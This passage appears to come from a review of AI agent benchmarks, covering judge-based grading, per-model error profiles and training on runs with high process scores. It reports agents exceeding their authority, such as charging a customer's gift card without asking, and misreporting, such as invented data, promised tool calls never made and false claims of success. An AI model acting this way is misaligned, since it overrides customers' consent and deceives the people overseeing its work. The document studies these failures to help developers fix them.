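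The HR onboarding task fits this pattern. Five leading models from four companies scored between 0.42 and 0.56 on it. They may all have missed the same essential record, or the grader may require details that a reasonable manager wouldn't. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but a person could find out in an afternoon by reading the five runs.

The same doubt applies to the comparison with repairs to files and programs, where pass rates are much higher and scripts do the grading without a model judge. Li and colleagues conclude that office work across several systems is harder for agents than local repair. That is probably true, but the two kinds of task also differ in how hard it is to earn 80% of the marks.

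Li and colleagues already record full runs, so the missing comparison would take little extra work. A judge could score the final responses alone, once with the answer key and once without. Counting the runs that passed this test but failed the full one would show how much the extra evidence contributed. Reading a sample of those runs would show whether the agents or the graders were at fault.

### Finding out what went wrong

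Cao and colleagues' error profiles are more useful to a developer deciding what to change in an agent than success rates, which only measure how often it fails. Among successful airline runs, 78% of Kimi's breaches involved misstating or breaking the policy. For Mistral, the largest group (28%) was misreported data, such as wrong totals and an invented flight. GPT-5 had the largest share of cases in which the agent's words and actions didn't match, often because it promised an action and never made the tool call.

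In two of the published cases, Kimi offered to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, then switched to the customer's gift card without asking when the booking system rejected the certificate. Both runs passed, so the success rate did not reveal the problem. The pattern is specific enough that a developer could probably prevent it by adding a sentence to the tool's description and a rule that any change of payment method needs the customer's consent.

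AgentLens also finds that habits differ between models. Most of the trial-and-error runs came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a disproportionate number of short, untested fixes, and the two Codex models tended to stop at incomplete fixes. Of the 122 lucky runs, 57 included no testing. Instructing Opus 4.6 to run the tests before finishing would be an obvious thing to try, but the same instruction would do little for GPT-4.1, which fails to stop when it should.

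Grading steps can also help diagnose failed runs. Ye and colleagues sorted the repeated failures in Claw-Eval and found that missing information gathering was the most common, at 21.9%. Stopping early accounted for 14.2%, and reporting actions that the agent hadn't performed accounted for only 2.5%. A developer with limited time would do better to make the agent gather more information before it answers than to check its final message for false claims.

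The 2.5% is far lower than the 36% of failed τ²-bench runs that Advani found ended with a false report of success, probably because the two figures measure different things. Ye and colleagues classify failed runs by cause, and a false report is often a consequence of the failure. An agent that stops halfway and announces that it has finished could reasonably be classified as stopping early.

ClawTrack has the only direct test of whether step grades can improve an agent. Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 runs by strong models on other benchmarks. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or for high process scores.

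| Model | Tasks passed at least once in three tries: random runs | Selected runs | Average task score: random runs | Selected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 44 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57 | 73 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 67 | 86 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

The first pair of columns appears to count tasks passed out of 229. The increase in passes is weak evidence on its own, because ClawTrack's pass rule includes the process score, which should rise after training on runs the judge scored highly. The task score is stronger evidence because it excludes the process score, and it rose by 0.084 to 0.090 at every size.

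However, the selected runs may have been better in other ways. High process scores may have gone mostly to runs by the strongest source models, or to runs on easier tasks that need fewer steps. Wu and colleagues could test this by repeating the experiment with runs from a single source model, matched by task, so that the two training sets differed only in how well the agent had worked.
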